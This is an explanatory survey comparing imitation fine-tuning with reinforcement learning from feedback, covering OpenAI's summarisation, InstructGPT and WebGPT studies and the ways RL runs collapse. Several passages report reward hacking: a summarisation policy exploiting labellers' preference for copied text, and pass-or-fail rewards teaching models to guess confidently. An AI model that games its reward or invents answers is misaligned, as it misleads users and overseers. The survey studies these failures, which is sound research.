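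Energy-based fine-tuning uses the same reference texts as imitation but trains on the policy's own samples. The policy reads the opening of a reference text and writes several continuations of eight tokens each. A frozen copy of the starting model converts each continuation, and the real one, into a vector φ that summarises its content. With n sampled continuations, the reward of continuation j is

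rⱼ = 2 φⱼ·φ(reference) − ( 2/(n − 1) ) × (sum of φⱼ·φᵢ over the other samples i)

The first term rewards similarity to the reference, and the second penalises similarity to the other samples, which discourages the policy from always writing the same thing. A policy gradient then updates the policy. Jelassi and colleagues compared this method with imitation and with reinforcement learning that used unit tests as the reward. The table shows each method's best result on coding problems. The last column gives the imitation loss per token on held-out reference solutions.

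| Training | Solved with the most probable tokens | Solved within 16 samples | Loss on references |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
| Imitation | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
| Reinforcement learning with unit tests | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 |

Imitation barely changed the number of problems solved. Energy-based fine-tuning did at least as well as reinforcement learning without running any tests, so in this case reference texts were enough once the policy was trained on its own outputs. Energy-based fine-tuning also worked on raw code without tests, solving 54.8 per cent of problems compared with 50.4 per cent for imitation.

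Reduced drift can explain only part of the gain. The method also achieved a lower loss than imitation on the reference solutions, and drift does not affect that loss because it measures how well the model continues text it did not write. The rest of the gain may come from a signal about meaning instead of exact wording. Each update takes longer than in imitation, and the researchers have tested the method only on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

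*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) extracts a reward from imitation training. The researchers fine-tune a model on 100,000 demonstrations and save a copy halfway through. The reward for each token is its log-probability under the finished model minus its log-probability under the halfway copy, so tokens that the second half of training made more likely get a high reward. When they changed the correct multiplier in a worked solution about overtime pay from 1.2 to 2.2, the reward dropped at the wrong digit. Reinforcement learning with this reward, on the same prompts, improved on the imitation-trained model across four pretrained models and four tests of instruction following. As with the reward models trained on old preference pairs, this reinforcement learning added no new human judgements.

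### Facts the model does not know

Goldberg considers another argument more important, and credits it to a talk by Schulman. Suppose a reference answer gives the birthplace of a little-known chemist. If the model learned that fact in pretraining, imitation teaches it to answer questions using facts it has learned. If it didn't, training still raises the probability of that answer. The model may memorise this one fact, which does little harm. But if it generalises, it learns to confidently name a birthplace for obscure people, whether or not it has any basis for one. Developers can't easily avoid such examples because they don't know which facts the model has learned. The same problem arises when they train a model on another model's answers, since the two have learned different facts.

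A reward, by contrast, depends on what the policy itself produces. Invented answers are usually wrong and score badly, while answers based on real knowledge score well. For this to teach a model to admit ignorance, the reward has to treat "I don't know" differently from a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. If the policy's answer is right with probability q, answering pays on average

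q − c(1 − q)

which is positive only when q is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 3, the policy should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. With c = 0, the usual pass-or-fail reward, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know" and sometimes scores better. Such a reward therefore teaches the model to guess, and reinforcement learning helps with honesty only if the designer sets a price on errors.

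Goldberg also points out that if a policy never produces "I don't know", the reward cannot reinforce that answer, so training may have to begin with some imitated refusals. The policy may then learn to refuse too often, and Goldberg warns that it is hard to design a reward that balances answering and refusing.

Goldberg's argument concerns questions that the model must answer from memory, and excludes tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where the facts are on the page. Goldberg also uses "reinforcement learning" to mean any method that scores the model's own answers, so the argument doesn't favour PPO over simpler methods. A developer can partly find out what a model knows by asking it each question, for example, twenty times and comparing its answers with the reference. The developer could then replace the reference with "I don't know" wherever the model nearly always fails, and train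 on the revised texts by ordinary imitation. But the revised texts suit only the model that the developer questioned, and the procedure still uses a step from reinforcement learning, which is sampling and checking the model's own answers.

Goldberg says the argument "provably holds", but the essay offers reasoning rather than an experiment. How strongly unfamiliar facts in the reference texts encourage a model to invent others would have to be measured, and it probably depends on how many of them the texts contain.

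### Covering every answer or settling on one

The KL divergence between two distributions depends on which of them supplies the samples. For a target distribution p and a policy π, the two versions are

Forward KL = sum over y of p(y) × log( p(y) / π(y) )

Reverse KL = sum over y of π(y) × log( π(y) / p(y) )

Imitation minimises the forward version, because its average loss on the reference texts equals the forward KL plus a constant that training can't change. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse version. Its target is the ideal policy π* that Korbak and colleagues derived, and its objective can be rewritten as

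expected reward − β KL(π, ρ) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

where Z does not depend on the policy.

The choice matters only when the policy can't match the target exactly. Suppose a theorem has two standard proofs, and 49 per cent of the target texts use each. The remaining 2 per cent start with one, finish with the other and prove nothing. A small model can't reliably track which proof it started, so it must either mix the two often or almost never use one of them.

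| | Proof A | Proof B | Muddle | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Policy that attempts both | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Policy that settles on A | 97.9% | 0.1% | 2% | 2.70 | 0.67 |

Forward KL favours the policy that attempts both proofs, because half the reference texts use proof B and a policy that almost never writes it incurs a large loss on every one of them. Reverse KL is averaged over the policy's own outputs, so it penalises every muddled proof but adds little penalty for omitting proof B, and it therefore favours the policy that almost always writes proof A.

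The first policy fails 40 per cent of the time, which is a serious drawback if users see only one answer. The second nearly always succeeds on this theorem, but it has almost lost a technique that another theorem might require, and sampling more answers will rarely recover it. Kruszewski and colleagues found this trade-off with Lean proofs.

A translation experiment by Jelassi and colleagues shows a similar pattern. They compared two rounds of imitation with one round of imitation followed by one of reinforcement learning, which rewarded overlap with a reference translation. On COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher on single samples (0.718 against 0.696). The model trained only by imitation scored higher when the researchers took the best of 16 samples for each sentence (0.795 against 0.781).

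The coding results are less clear-cut. Reinforcement learning raised the loss on the reference solutions from 0.338 to 0.774, so the typical probability of a reference token fell from 71 to 46 per cent. The resulting policy wrote less like the reference authors, but it still produced enough working solutions of its own to solve more problems within 16 attempts than the imitation-trained policy.

Developers can also lower an imitation-trained model's temperature after training, which makes it sample probable tokens even more often. Cao and colleagues found that this stops the growth in uncertainty but raises the loss on real text, so the model covers less of what people write. Instruction-tuned versions of the models showed the same tradeoff, and the largest had become less uncertain about their own outputs than about real text. Cao and colleagues also proved that a model could in principle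 stop the growth without losing coverage, by adjusting each token's probability according to how uncertain the rest of the text would then become. Their procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

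## Experiments on abstract targets: summaries, instructions and web research

A good summary is harder to define than a happy sentence. It has to be accurate, cover what matters and leave out the rest, and two good summaries of the same text may share few phrases. Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI tried RLHF on summaries, general instructions and questions that require web research. In all three cases, human judges preferred the results to those of imitation, and these experiments made RLHF a standard part of training assistants. It is less clear from them how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

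### Summaries made by copying

Ziegler and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 model they had used for happy stories to summarise Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail in up to 75 tokens. Labellers again picked the best of four outputs. The team used 60,000 of these choices for the main policies, twelve times as many as for the style tasks. They collected the choices during training and retrained the reward model 19 times on judgements of the policy's latest output. As a baseline, they trained the same model to imitate the human-written summaries in each dataset. Each dataset contained far more than 60,000 examples.

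For each pair of methods, three labellers compared summaries of 1,024 texts. The table shows how often the majority preferred the reinforcement learning policy.

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written references | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The policy does well in the first two rows, but in the third it loses to a rule that requires no learning. The team called the policy a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit and 98 per cent of the time on news, while only 1 to 3 per cent of the sentences in the human references appear in the source. The copying was selective. On Reddit the policy opened with the first three words of the post in 28 per cent of cases, but in only 0.2 per cent when the post began with a greeting such as "hi". The model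 also skipped greetings before any fine-tuning, so it may not have learned this from the reward.

Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset. For the reinforcement learning policy, 26 were accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for the imitation model. The imitation model paraphrased, as its reference summaries did, but often swapped names or joined parts of sentences that did not belong together. Labellers were instructed to penalise inaccuracy, but their instructions did not mention copying, so the policy could satisfy them by copying true sentences from the source.

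That doesn't explain why labellers also preferred the first three sentences of a post to the human reference 97 per cent of the time. The researchers thought the references were accurate and conveyed the overall message better. OpenAI concluded that labellers who wanted to work quickly looked for copied text and chose it. On Reddit posts, labellers picked the same summary as a researcher 46 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for two researchers and 25 per cent for guessing.

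PPO optimised its target successfully, but the target was wrong because the reward model had learned the labellers' shortcut, which PPO then exploited. Starting PPO from the imitation model reduced copying to 6 per cent on Reddit and 30 per cent on news, and gave the best scores for overlap with the reference summaries. But only 11 of 30 summaries were accurate on Reddit and 20 of 30 on news, and labellers preferred the model that copied more in 80 per cent of comparisons on Reddit and 74 per cent on news.

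### Better labels and larger models

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues put much of their effort into improving the labels. They collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, which made quality easier to check. They gave new labellers paid training and feedback on their choices, and dismissed the weakest performers. Labellers wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean before reading the post, because ambiguities are harder to notice afterwards. Labellers ended up agreeing with researchers on 77 per cent of pairs, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent). The models were also larger, at 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters.

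The task was again to summarise Reddit posts, and the references were the posters' own summaries. The team kept only references of 24 to 48 tokens, partly because very short ones tended to be poor. Judges preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF policy's summaries to the references 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for an imitation model ten times as large.

The imitation model came fairly close to matching the posters' summaries. It won 43 per cent of its comparisons with them, and a perfect imitation would win half. Judges also gave the top score on a seven-point scale to 20 per cent of the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation model's summaries, 23 per cent of the references and 45 per cent of the RLHF policy's summaries. So the gap between the methods comes mostly from the references, which were not very good by the judges' standards, and imitation training does not measure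 the quality of the text it copies.

The RLHF summaries were also longer, which helps a summary cover more of the post. Length explains about a third of the gap between RLHF and imitation at 6.7 billion parameters. When length is controlled for, judges still preferred the larger RLHF policy's summaries to the references about 65 per cent of the time.

The result on news articles is harder to explain by the habits of Reddit users. Without any training on news, the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF policy summarised articles almost as well as a model of the same size that had imitated news summaries, and it used about half as many tokens. Models that had only imitated Reddit summaries did much worse on news. What the reward model had learned about summaries carried over to a different kind of text. But training the larger policy with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, on top of the work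 of collecting nearly 65,000 comparisons.

### Following instructions

InstructGPT had a much less specific target. Its prompts came mainly from OpenAI's customers, who asked for stories, advertisements, ideas, rewrites and answers to questions. The best-known result is that labellers preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, but GPT-3 had no fine-tuning, so this doesn't compare reinforcement learning with imitation. Ouyang and colleagues also compared the final 175-billion-parameter model with the imitation model of the same size, which was the first stage of its training. Labellers preferred the final model in 73.4 per cent of comparisons, plus or minus 2 percentage points.

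The imitation model was a strong baseline. The team trained it for 16 passes through the demonstrations because people's ratings kept improving, even though its loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first pass. Next-token loss was evidently a poor guide to quality as people judged it. The team used the reward model's scores to choose which version to keep, so the baseline had already benefited slightly from the comparison data.

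More reference texts alone would not have closed the gap. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which turn existing language tasks into instructions. Those models won only 29.8 and 26.8 per cent of comparisons with the model that had imitated demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. The public collections are weighted towards tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and short questions, while more than half of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing or ideas. As with the film reviews, reference texts helped to the extent that they covered the situations the model would face.

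Reinforcement learning used about twelve times as much compute as imitation, but far less than pretraining. Imitation took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second), the PPO stage took 60, and pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. A developer who has already paid for pretraining may therefore care less about the extra compute than about the cost of the people involved and the risk that the run will fail.

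### Sixty-four attempts at web research

In 2021, Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same method to a longer task. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer open-ended questions using a text-only web browser, and called the system WebGPT. The questions came mostly from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model issued commands to search, follow links and save quotations, and then wrote an answer with references. The team trained an imitation model on about 6,000 demonstrations of people doing this task, and a reward model on about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers.

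They then tried two ways of improving on imitation. One was to train the imitation model further with PPO. The other was to sample 64 answers to each question from the unchanged imitation model and keep the one that the reward model scored highest. For the models with 175 billion parameters, judges preferred PPO's answers to those of plain imitation 58 per cent of the time, and preferred the best of 64 imitation answers 68 per cent of the time. Combining the methods added little to choosing the best of 64 alone.

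The best WebGPT system used no reinforcement learning. Judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time, and to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69 per cent of the time. A model trained by imitation can outperform the people it copied when it generates many answers and has a reliable way to choose among them.

Selection has a particular advantage in web research because a search may lead to a useful page or to nothing. With 64 attempts, the system can look in many places and judge the findings afterwards, while the PPO policy has only one search. The reward model had also learned mostly from answers produced by imitation and selection, so its scores were probably less reliable for PPO's answers. Both points would matter less for short summaries, where Stiennon and colleagues found PPO and selection about equal.

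Selection generates 64 answers to every question and shows one. PPO requires extra compute during training, but afterwards each answer takes no more compute than before. The comparison therefore gives selection far more compute per answer, and for a service with many users that difference can determine which method to use. A developer can avoid generating 64 answers each time by training the model to imitate the selected ones, which is roughly what SuperHF does.

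### An unsuccessful attempt with music

*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes the writer Gwern's attempt to get OpenAI's released 2019 code working at home between November 2019 and January 2020. Gwern started from a small GPT-2 model that had learned by imitation to write folk tunes in ABC notation, which represents music as text. The plan was to rate pairs of tunes, train a reward model on the ratings, run PPO, rate the new output and repeat. Gwern had first tried poetry but gave it up after a few rounds, because poems took too long to judge and each was flawed in a different way.

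The music project went through about 23 rounds. Gwern listened to roughly ten seconds of each tune and rated 7,429 pairs (counting ties twice) in more than 40 hours of concentrated work. PPO repeatedly collapsed, often into a single endlessly repeated note. A stronger KL penalty changed how the runs collapsed but did not prevent it. Gwern stopped the last run shortly before its expected collapse and compared the policy's tunes with the imitation model's in a blind test. The PPO tunes won 93 of 210 comparisons.

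That is 44 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 38 to 51. PPO may have made the tunes slightly worse or left them about the same, but a substantial improvement is very unlikely. The test was also biased in PPO's favour, because the judge's own taste had trained the reward model. By contrast, removing unnecessary spaces from the music used for imitation training made an immediate, audible difference.

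Gwern mainly suspected that there were too few ratings. The 7,429 were far fewer than the 60,000 used for summaries, but 5,000 had been enough to teach a happy or descriptive style. Counting ratings is also misleading because some are more informative than others. In OpenAI's experiments, the competing texts continued the same passage or summarised the same post, so a preference could be traced to the differences between them. Gwern compared unrelated tunes, which differ in almost every respect. The scripts also rated thousands of pairs automatically when a tune would not play or contained a known fault. These made up about 70 per cent of the final 25,508 ratings, so the reward model may have learned mainly to recognise invalid notation.

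The reward model gave high scores to tunes that repeated the same few notes, a fault any listener notices at once, which is direct evidence that it was weak. Adding such tunes to the training data as losers only led PPO to produce slightly different ones. The reward model may have been weak partly because it was too small. For summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling its parameters raised it by about 1.8. If those rates held for music, going from 7,400 ratings to 60,000 would add about 3 points, and going from Gwern's model of 117 million parameters to one of 1.3 billion would add about 6. Nobody knows whether they do, but on these figures a larger model would have helped more than several hundred more hours of rating tunes.

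The optimiser is the remaining possible cause. Gwern had two consumer graphics cards, while OpenAI used eight much more powerful ones, and he cut the number of samples in each PPO batch from 512 to 18. This makes the random error in each gradient estimate about five times as large. Gwern also chose the learning rate and other settings by judgement rather than by a systematic search, and said afterwards that a search might have helped.

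A small experiment would separate the last two explanations. The imitation model writes 64 tunes, the reward model scores them, and raters compare the highest-scoring tune blind with an ordinary sample. If the highest-scoring tune is no better, no optimiser could have made the project succeed. If it is clearly better, the problem was PPO, and selection would have been a simpler way to get good tunes. Stiennon and colleagues and the WebGPT team both had this comparison, so their results are more informative about reinforcement learning than a win over imitation alone would be.

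### Judges and labour

Two features of OpenAI's experiments make the victories over imitation less informative than the percentages suggest.

The judges were largely the labellers whose choices had trained the reward models. They like summaries from a model trained on Reddit summaries about as much as the Reddit summaries themselves, and they like summaries from a model trained on their own preferences more. This is to be expected, so the result mainly confirms that the training worked. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous", and their own results show why, since a policy that copied text beat human writers 96 per cent of the time.

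The objection is weaker against the later work. In the summarisation study of 2020, the labellers' choices matched the researchers' judgement. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of workers who had produced none of the training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT's answers at about the same rate as the first. The team also divided the original labellers into five groups and tested reward models on the group left out of training. The models predicted the preferences of these unfamiliar labellers with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.4 per cent for the labellers they were trained on. InstructGPT's demonstrations also came from the labellers themselves, so the imitation model could learn what they liked too.

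Other people may still not share the standards the labellers learned on the job. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed factors that might affect it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges like this because they told labellers to reward epistemic humility. A second group of workers from the same suppliers might not catch such a fault.

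The more serious problem, which Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged, is that they didn't test an imitation model whose demonstrations had taken as much labour as the comparisons. Two thousand hours at ten minutes per summary would have produced 12,000 careful demonstrations, written to the same guidelines that the judges applied. Nobody knows how well a model trained on those would have done. The InstructGPT comparison has a milder version of the problem, since the final model was trained on the rankings as well as the demonstrations.

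Imitation might have lost anyway. If the account based on the generation-verification gap is right, comparisons are the better data to buy. Stiennon and colleagues expected comparisons to have a larger advantage on tasks where a good demonstration takes great skill or a long time. The advantage may be small for a 40-token summary of a Reddit post.

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to supplying the control, with language models in place of the annotators. Many developers at the time had GPT-3.5 write the reference answers and the stronger GPT-4 judge the outputs, then reported that training on the judgements improved on imitation. Sharma and colleagues found that this improvement came almost entirely from the difference between the two teachers. When GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers, imitation alone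 did better than the existing methods that added AI feedback. This shows that a difference in the quality of the references can be mistaken for an advantage of the training method. The result may not carry over to people, who find it much harder to write an excellent answer than to recognise one.

### The same answers, copied or rewarded

Another way to equalise the annotation is to give both methods the same reference texts, so that neither has human judgement the other lacks. Wang and colleagues did this when they rewarded outputs for matching the reference answers in meaning. Their evaluation also avoids the first objection, because the judge in AlpacaEval is a language model that played no part in the training.

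The gains reported above for Qwen with 7 billion parameters came from one of two collections of answers and the smaller of two scoring networks. The full results are more varied. These are the AlpacaEval win rates, adjusted for the length of the answers, with the larger scoring network:

| Model and collection | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
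| Llama, 8 billion parameters, TULU | 4.1% | 7.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion, TULU | 8.3% | 14.2% | 17.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, TULU | 14.1% | 20.1% | 20.5% |
| Llama, 8 billion, INFINITY | 14.9% | 10.8% | 30.5% |
| Qwen, 7 billion, INFINITY | 21.0% | 30.4% | 31.9% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, INFINITY | 37.1% | 42.2% | 46.5% |

Reinforcement learning beats imitation in five of the six rows, and doing both, in that order, is best in all six. On Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended answers, reinforcement learning led in every case, but most scores were so low that the differences mean little. The adjustment for length sometimes matters. On TULU, the largest model's answers were 28 per cent shorter after reinforcement learning than after imitation, and without the adjustment imitation would have been slightly ahead, at 10.9 per cent against 10.4.

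The exception in the table is Llama on INFINITY, and Llama also did badly without imitation on IFEval, a test of explicit requests that a program can check, such as a word limit. Before training it scored 18 per cent. Imitation of the TULU answers raised this to 58.4 per cent, but reinforcement learning alone left it at 20.6 with the small scoring network and lowered it to 13.7 with the large one. An answer can match the reference closely in meaning and still be twice as long as the user allowed, so this reward barely depends on whether the model has followed such requests. The reference answers mostly meet them, so a model that imitates those answers learns to meet them too. After imitation, reinforcement learning with the large network raised Llama's score further, to 65.8 per cent. Qwen with 7 billion parameters started at 42 per cent, and on that model imitation and reinforcement learning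 scored within a few points of each other on TULU, while reinforcement learning scored higher on INFINITY.

Both methods in the experiment used the same human data, but reinforcement learning used more compute because it sampled eight answers for every prompt. It also benefited from outside data, because the scoring networks had learned what counts as similar from other texts. The reward that Li and colleagues extracted from imitation training needs no such network, and it also led to better instruction following than imitation alone. Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that, on open-ended requests, adding a round of reinforcement learning after imitation produces better results from the same reference answers.

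The choice of reference answers mattered even more than the choice of method. For each of the three models, plain imitation of the INFINITY answers scored higher on AlpacaEval than any method trained on TULU. With the largest model, the scores were 37.1 per cent and 20.5 per cent. A developer with mediocre reference answers and a limited budget would probably gain more on such a test by replacing the answers than by adding reinforcement learning.

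## How reinforcement learning runs break down

Gwern's music policy collapsed repeatedly, often into one endlessly repeated note. Imitation rarely fails like that because its training data don't depend on the model's output, so after a bad update, the next batch of reference texts pulls the model back towards the same target. In reinforcement learning, the policy trains on its own output, so a bad update can also degrade the next batch of training data.

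### How one bad update leads to another

Suppose a policy ends 30 per cent of its solutions to mathematics problems by checking the arithmetic, and that checking helps. GRPO samples eight solutions to one problem, and by chance the checked ones are wrong. If the learning rate is too high, the update might cut the share of checked solutions to 1 per cent. Before the update, 94 per cent of groups of eight contained at least one checked solution. Now only 8 per cent do, so the policy has few chances to learn that checking helps. It also makes more mistakes, so more groups fail completely and provide no gradient. A set of reference solutions would still contain as many checks as before, so imitating them could repair the damage.

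Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, trace the fragility of reinforcement learning to this dependence of the data on the policy. How far an update shifts the policy is therefore as important as how much it raises the reward. For a small change Δ in the parameters, the shift is approximately

KL(old policy, new policy) ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to a change in each direction. Doubling the step roughly quadruples the shift. Two steps of the same length can also have very different effects, and a step that barely changes the expected reward can greatly change what the policy writes next.

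Practitioners usually keep a run stable by taking small steps, each averaged over many outputs. According to Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, typical settings are a learning rate of three millionths or less and thousands of outputs per update. When they raised the learning rate and shrank the batches on MATH, GRPO collapsed. Their method uses the network's last layer to estimate how far each sample would shift the policy, and drops the tokens that cause the most abrupt shifts. It typically dropped fewer than 8 per cent of tokens, stayed stable at the higher learning rate and smaller batch size, and needed up to 30 times fewer samples than GRPO did at the usual settings. On these benchmarks, then, GRPO needed many of its samples because it had to take small steps to avoid collapse.

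### Outputs that become too alike

The entropy of a policy measures how random its next token is. If the possible tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

−( p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … )

which is zero when one token has all the probability. Some loss of entropy is simply learning, since a policy that has found the answer should guess less. Practitioners speak of entropy collapse when the outputs become so alike that comparing them teaches the policy nothing.

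GRPO tends towards this state. It gives every token of a successful output the same positive advantage, even tokens that didn't contribute to the success, so probability concentrates on whichever successful outputs the policy happened to sample. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) identifies this as one cause of the collapse, along with a clipping rule that favours increases in probability over decreases. Clipping also limits how much the probability of rare tokens can rise. If the limit is 1.2 times the old probability, a token at 0.6 can rise to 0.72 before that batch stops pushing it up, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012.

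*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records the complete collapse of a 30-billion-parameter model trained in successive rounds, each starting from the result of the one before. In the fifth round, entropy fell to 0.69 by the fourth update. From about the twenty-first update, all four outputs in each group were nearly identical, so every advantage was zero. The size of the gradient fell from about 0.15 to 0.003. Only the KL penalty still had an effect, and it pulled the policy back towards the starting model without teaching it anything about the task. The run continued like this until its seventieth update.

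Clipping alone doesn't prevent such a collapse, because it limits the change in each batch and not over the whole run. If 25 batches each raise a token's probability by 20 per cent, the probability ends up 95 times as high. *Learning to Present* (2026), which trains a model to make slides, used clipping without a KL penalty, and after 1,000 steps the policy produced much the same output every time. Sampling only two outputs per prompt probably made this worse, because GRPO's advantages are then always +1 and −1, however small the difference between the rewards. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch with a reward only at the end of each output, and when GRPO had no KL penalty, the models made more errors as training went on.

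The penalty can also slow learning. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained to write CUDA kernels, which are programs for Nvidia's graphics processors. When its outputs became repetitive and nonsensical, the researchers added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, but the reward then stopped rising. Limiting the size of each gradient worked better because it restricted changes to the policy without penalizing it for differing from the starting model.

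### When training makes correct answers less likely

Some runs fail in the opposite way, with entropy rising until the policy writes random tokens. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer questions by calling a search engine. In one GRPO run, the reward rose steadily and the gradients looked normal, but from about step 60 the policy assigned less and less probability to its own correct responses. After step 120 that probability dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the run collapsed.

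An update meant to reinforce correct responses can make them rarer, because good and bad attempts often begin the same way. A model may send the right search query, retrieve the right documents and then misread them. GRPO gives the whole attempt, including the query, a negative advantage. By step 140, about 60 per cent of failed attempts began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a successful attempt.

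If two of eight attempts succeed and all eight begin with the same query, the updates to that query cancel, because two advantages of +1.73 balance six of −0.58. But the gradient is larger for unlikely tokens, as with "Berlin" and "Munich", and failed attempts often contain unlikely tokens. The network represents failed and successful attempts in similar ways, so a large update that makes the failed attempts less likely also makes the successful ones less likely. The policy becomes less confident and gives its tokens lower probabilities, which makes the next updates larger. In the steps just before the collapse, a single update lowered the probability of correct responses for more than half of the questions tested.

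PPO stays comparatively stable on this kind of task. Deng and colleagues kept GRPO but added a penalty that applies only when a response becomes less likely, and only to the tokens that caused the drop. Average scores were 45 per cent higher than with ordinary GRPO for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37 per cent higher for a 7-billion-parameter model. Because ordinary GRPO tends to collapse here, much of that gain may come simply from finishing the run.

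A cruder remedy is to weaken all negative updates. *GRPO-λ* (2025) limits negative advantages to −0.1 and reports that doing so was crucial for keeping the KL divergence from exploding. In the example above, each failure would carry about a sixth of its usual weight, so the policy would also learn less from its mistakes.

### Extreme probability ratios

PPO and GRPO weight each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. This ratio stays near 1 if training uses each batch only a few times. With more reuse, the current policy moves further from the one that generated the batch.

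Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested how much GRPO can reuse each batch of outputs. They made 1,024 updates per batch, compared with about four in ordinary systems. With the usual clipping band of 0.8 to 1.2, more and more tokens fell outside the band and stopped contributing to the updates, and accuracy levelled off early. With a band of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

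The warning sign was a token from a failed response whose probability had fallen below one ten-thousandth of its original value. The run still collapsed when the researchers ignored such tokens, but it became stable when they ignored the tokens that came after them. This is because GRPO weights each token by that token's ratio alone and leaves out the ratios of the tokens before it. Multiplying those earlier ratios shows how much more or less often the current policy would write the same opening. If one of them is 0.0001, the policy now writes that opening about 10,000 times less often, but a later token with a ratio of 0.9 still gets nearly its full weight. The updates then keep changing the policy's behaviour in situations that it almost never reaches.

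Tian and colleagues therefore drop a whole failed response if it contains such a token. With this rule, they needed four rounds of sampling, compared with 1,024 for ordinary GRPO. Training was 1.53 times as fast on average across five models, and accuracy on mathematics matched or exceeded ordinary GRPO's for four of them.

Other methods change the clipping rule itself. Fakoor and colleagues compare several. DAPO sets separate upper and lower limits, so that unlikely tokens have more room to rise. CISPO caps the weight of a token but never removes its gradient. GSPO replaces the separate ratios with a single one for the whole output:

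( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )^(1/T)

where π_old is the policy that wrote the output and T is its length in tokens. In an output of 1,000 tokens, if one has a ratio of 0.0001 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the result is 0.991. A single wild value therefore has almost no effect.

GSPO's averaging of token ratios across an output is particularly useful for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A small change in the parameters can send a token to a different subnetwork and abruptly change its probability. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) credits GSPO with stopping the collapses that token-level ratios cause in these models. However, the average can hide a few badly mismatched tokens, and when it leaves the permitted range, the entire output stops contributing to the update.

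These methods also share a practical cost, which is that someone has to choose the limits before training and often has to choose them again for a new task or a larger model. Fakoor and colleagues instead calculate the limit from each batch, using the effective sample size

(average ratio)² / (average of the squared ratios)

P3O limits each update using the batch's normalized effective sample size, which measures how even the tokens' probability ratios are. Each ratio is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. The measure is the square of the ratios' sum, divided by the number of tokens times the sum of the squared ratios. It equals 1 when all the ratios are equal, and 0.41 for four tokens with ratios of 10, 1, 1 and 1. P3O caps every token's weight at this value and pulls the policy more strongly towards the one that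 wrote the batch as the value falls. This removes the need to tune the clipping band, but learning slows when the ratios are uneven.

### Two programs that compute different probabilities

The ratio can differ from 1 even for an output that the policy has just generated. Most developers sample with one program, designed for speed, and compute gradients with another. The two programs round numbers differently or add them in a different order, so the same parameters give slightly different probabilities. Some developers also sample at lower precision, which widens the gap.

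Fakoor and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base in a 16-bit number format and sampled from it in an 8-bit one. By iteration 30, the model trained with GRPO scored below the untrained model on all five mathematics benchmarks, while the model trained with P3O stayed above it. None of the outputs came from an outdated version of the model, so the mismatch in precision was enough to ruin the GRPO run. However, they did not use a KL penalty towards the starting model, which might have slowed the decline.

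Small models have a similar problem inside the training program. The bfloat16 format uses only seven bits for a number's fraction, so near 10 it can represent values only in steps of 1/16. For a token with a log-probability of about −10, an error of one step changes the ratio by 6 per cent. One such error is tolerable, but 200 in the same direction would multiply the ratio for the whole text by about 268,000.

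Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, report probability ratios above a million in the first few updates when they ran PPO on models with fewer than 200 million parameters. They switched to 32-bit numbers, skipped any small batch with an average ratio above 5, and restored the previous parameters whenever an update produced an invalid number. All fifteen of their runs then trained stably. They also found that a standard software library had frozen the parameters it was supposed to train, so the policy generated outputs and the program computed a loss while the parameters stayed the same.

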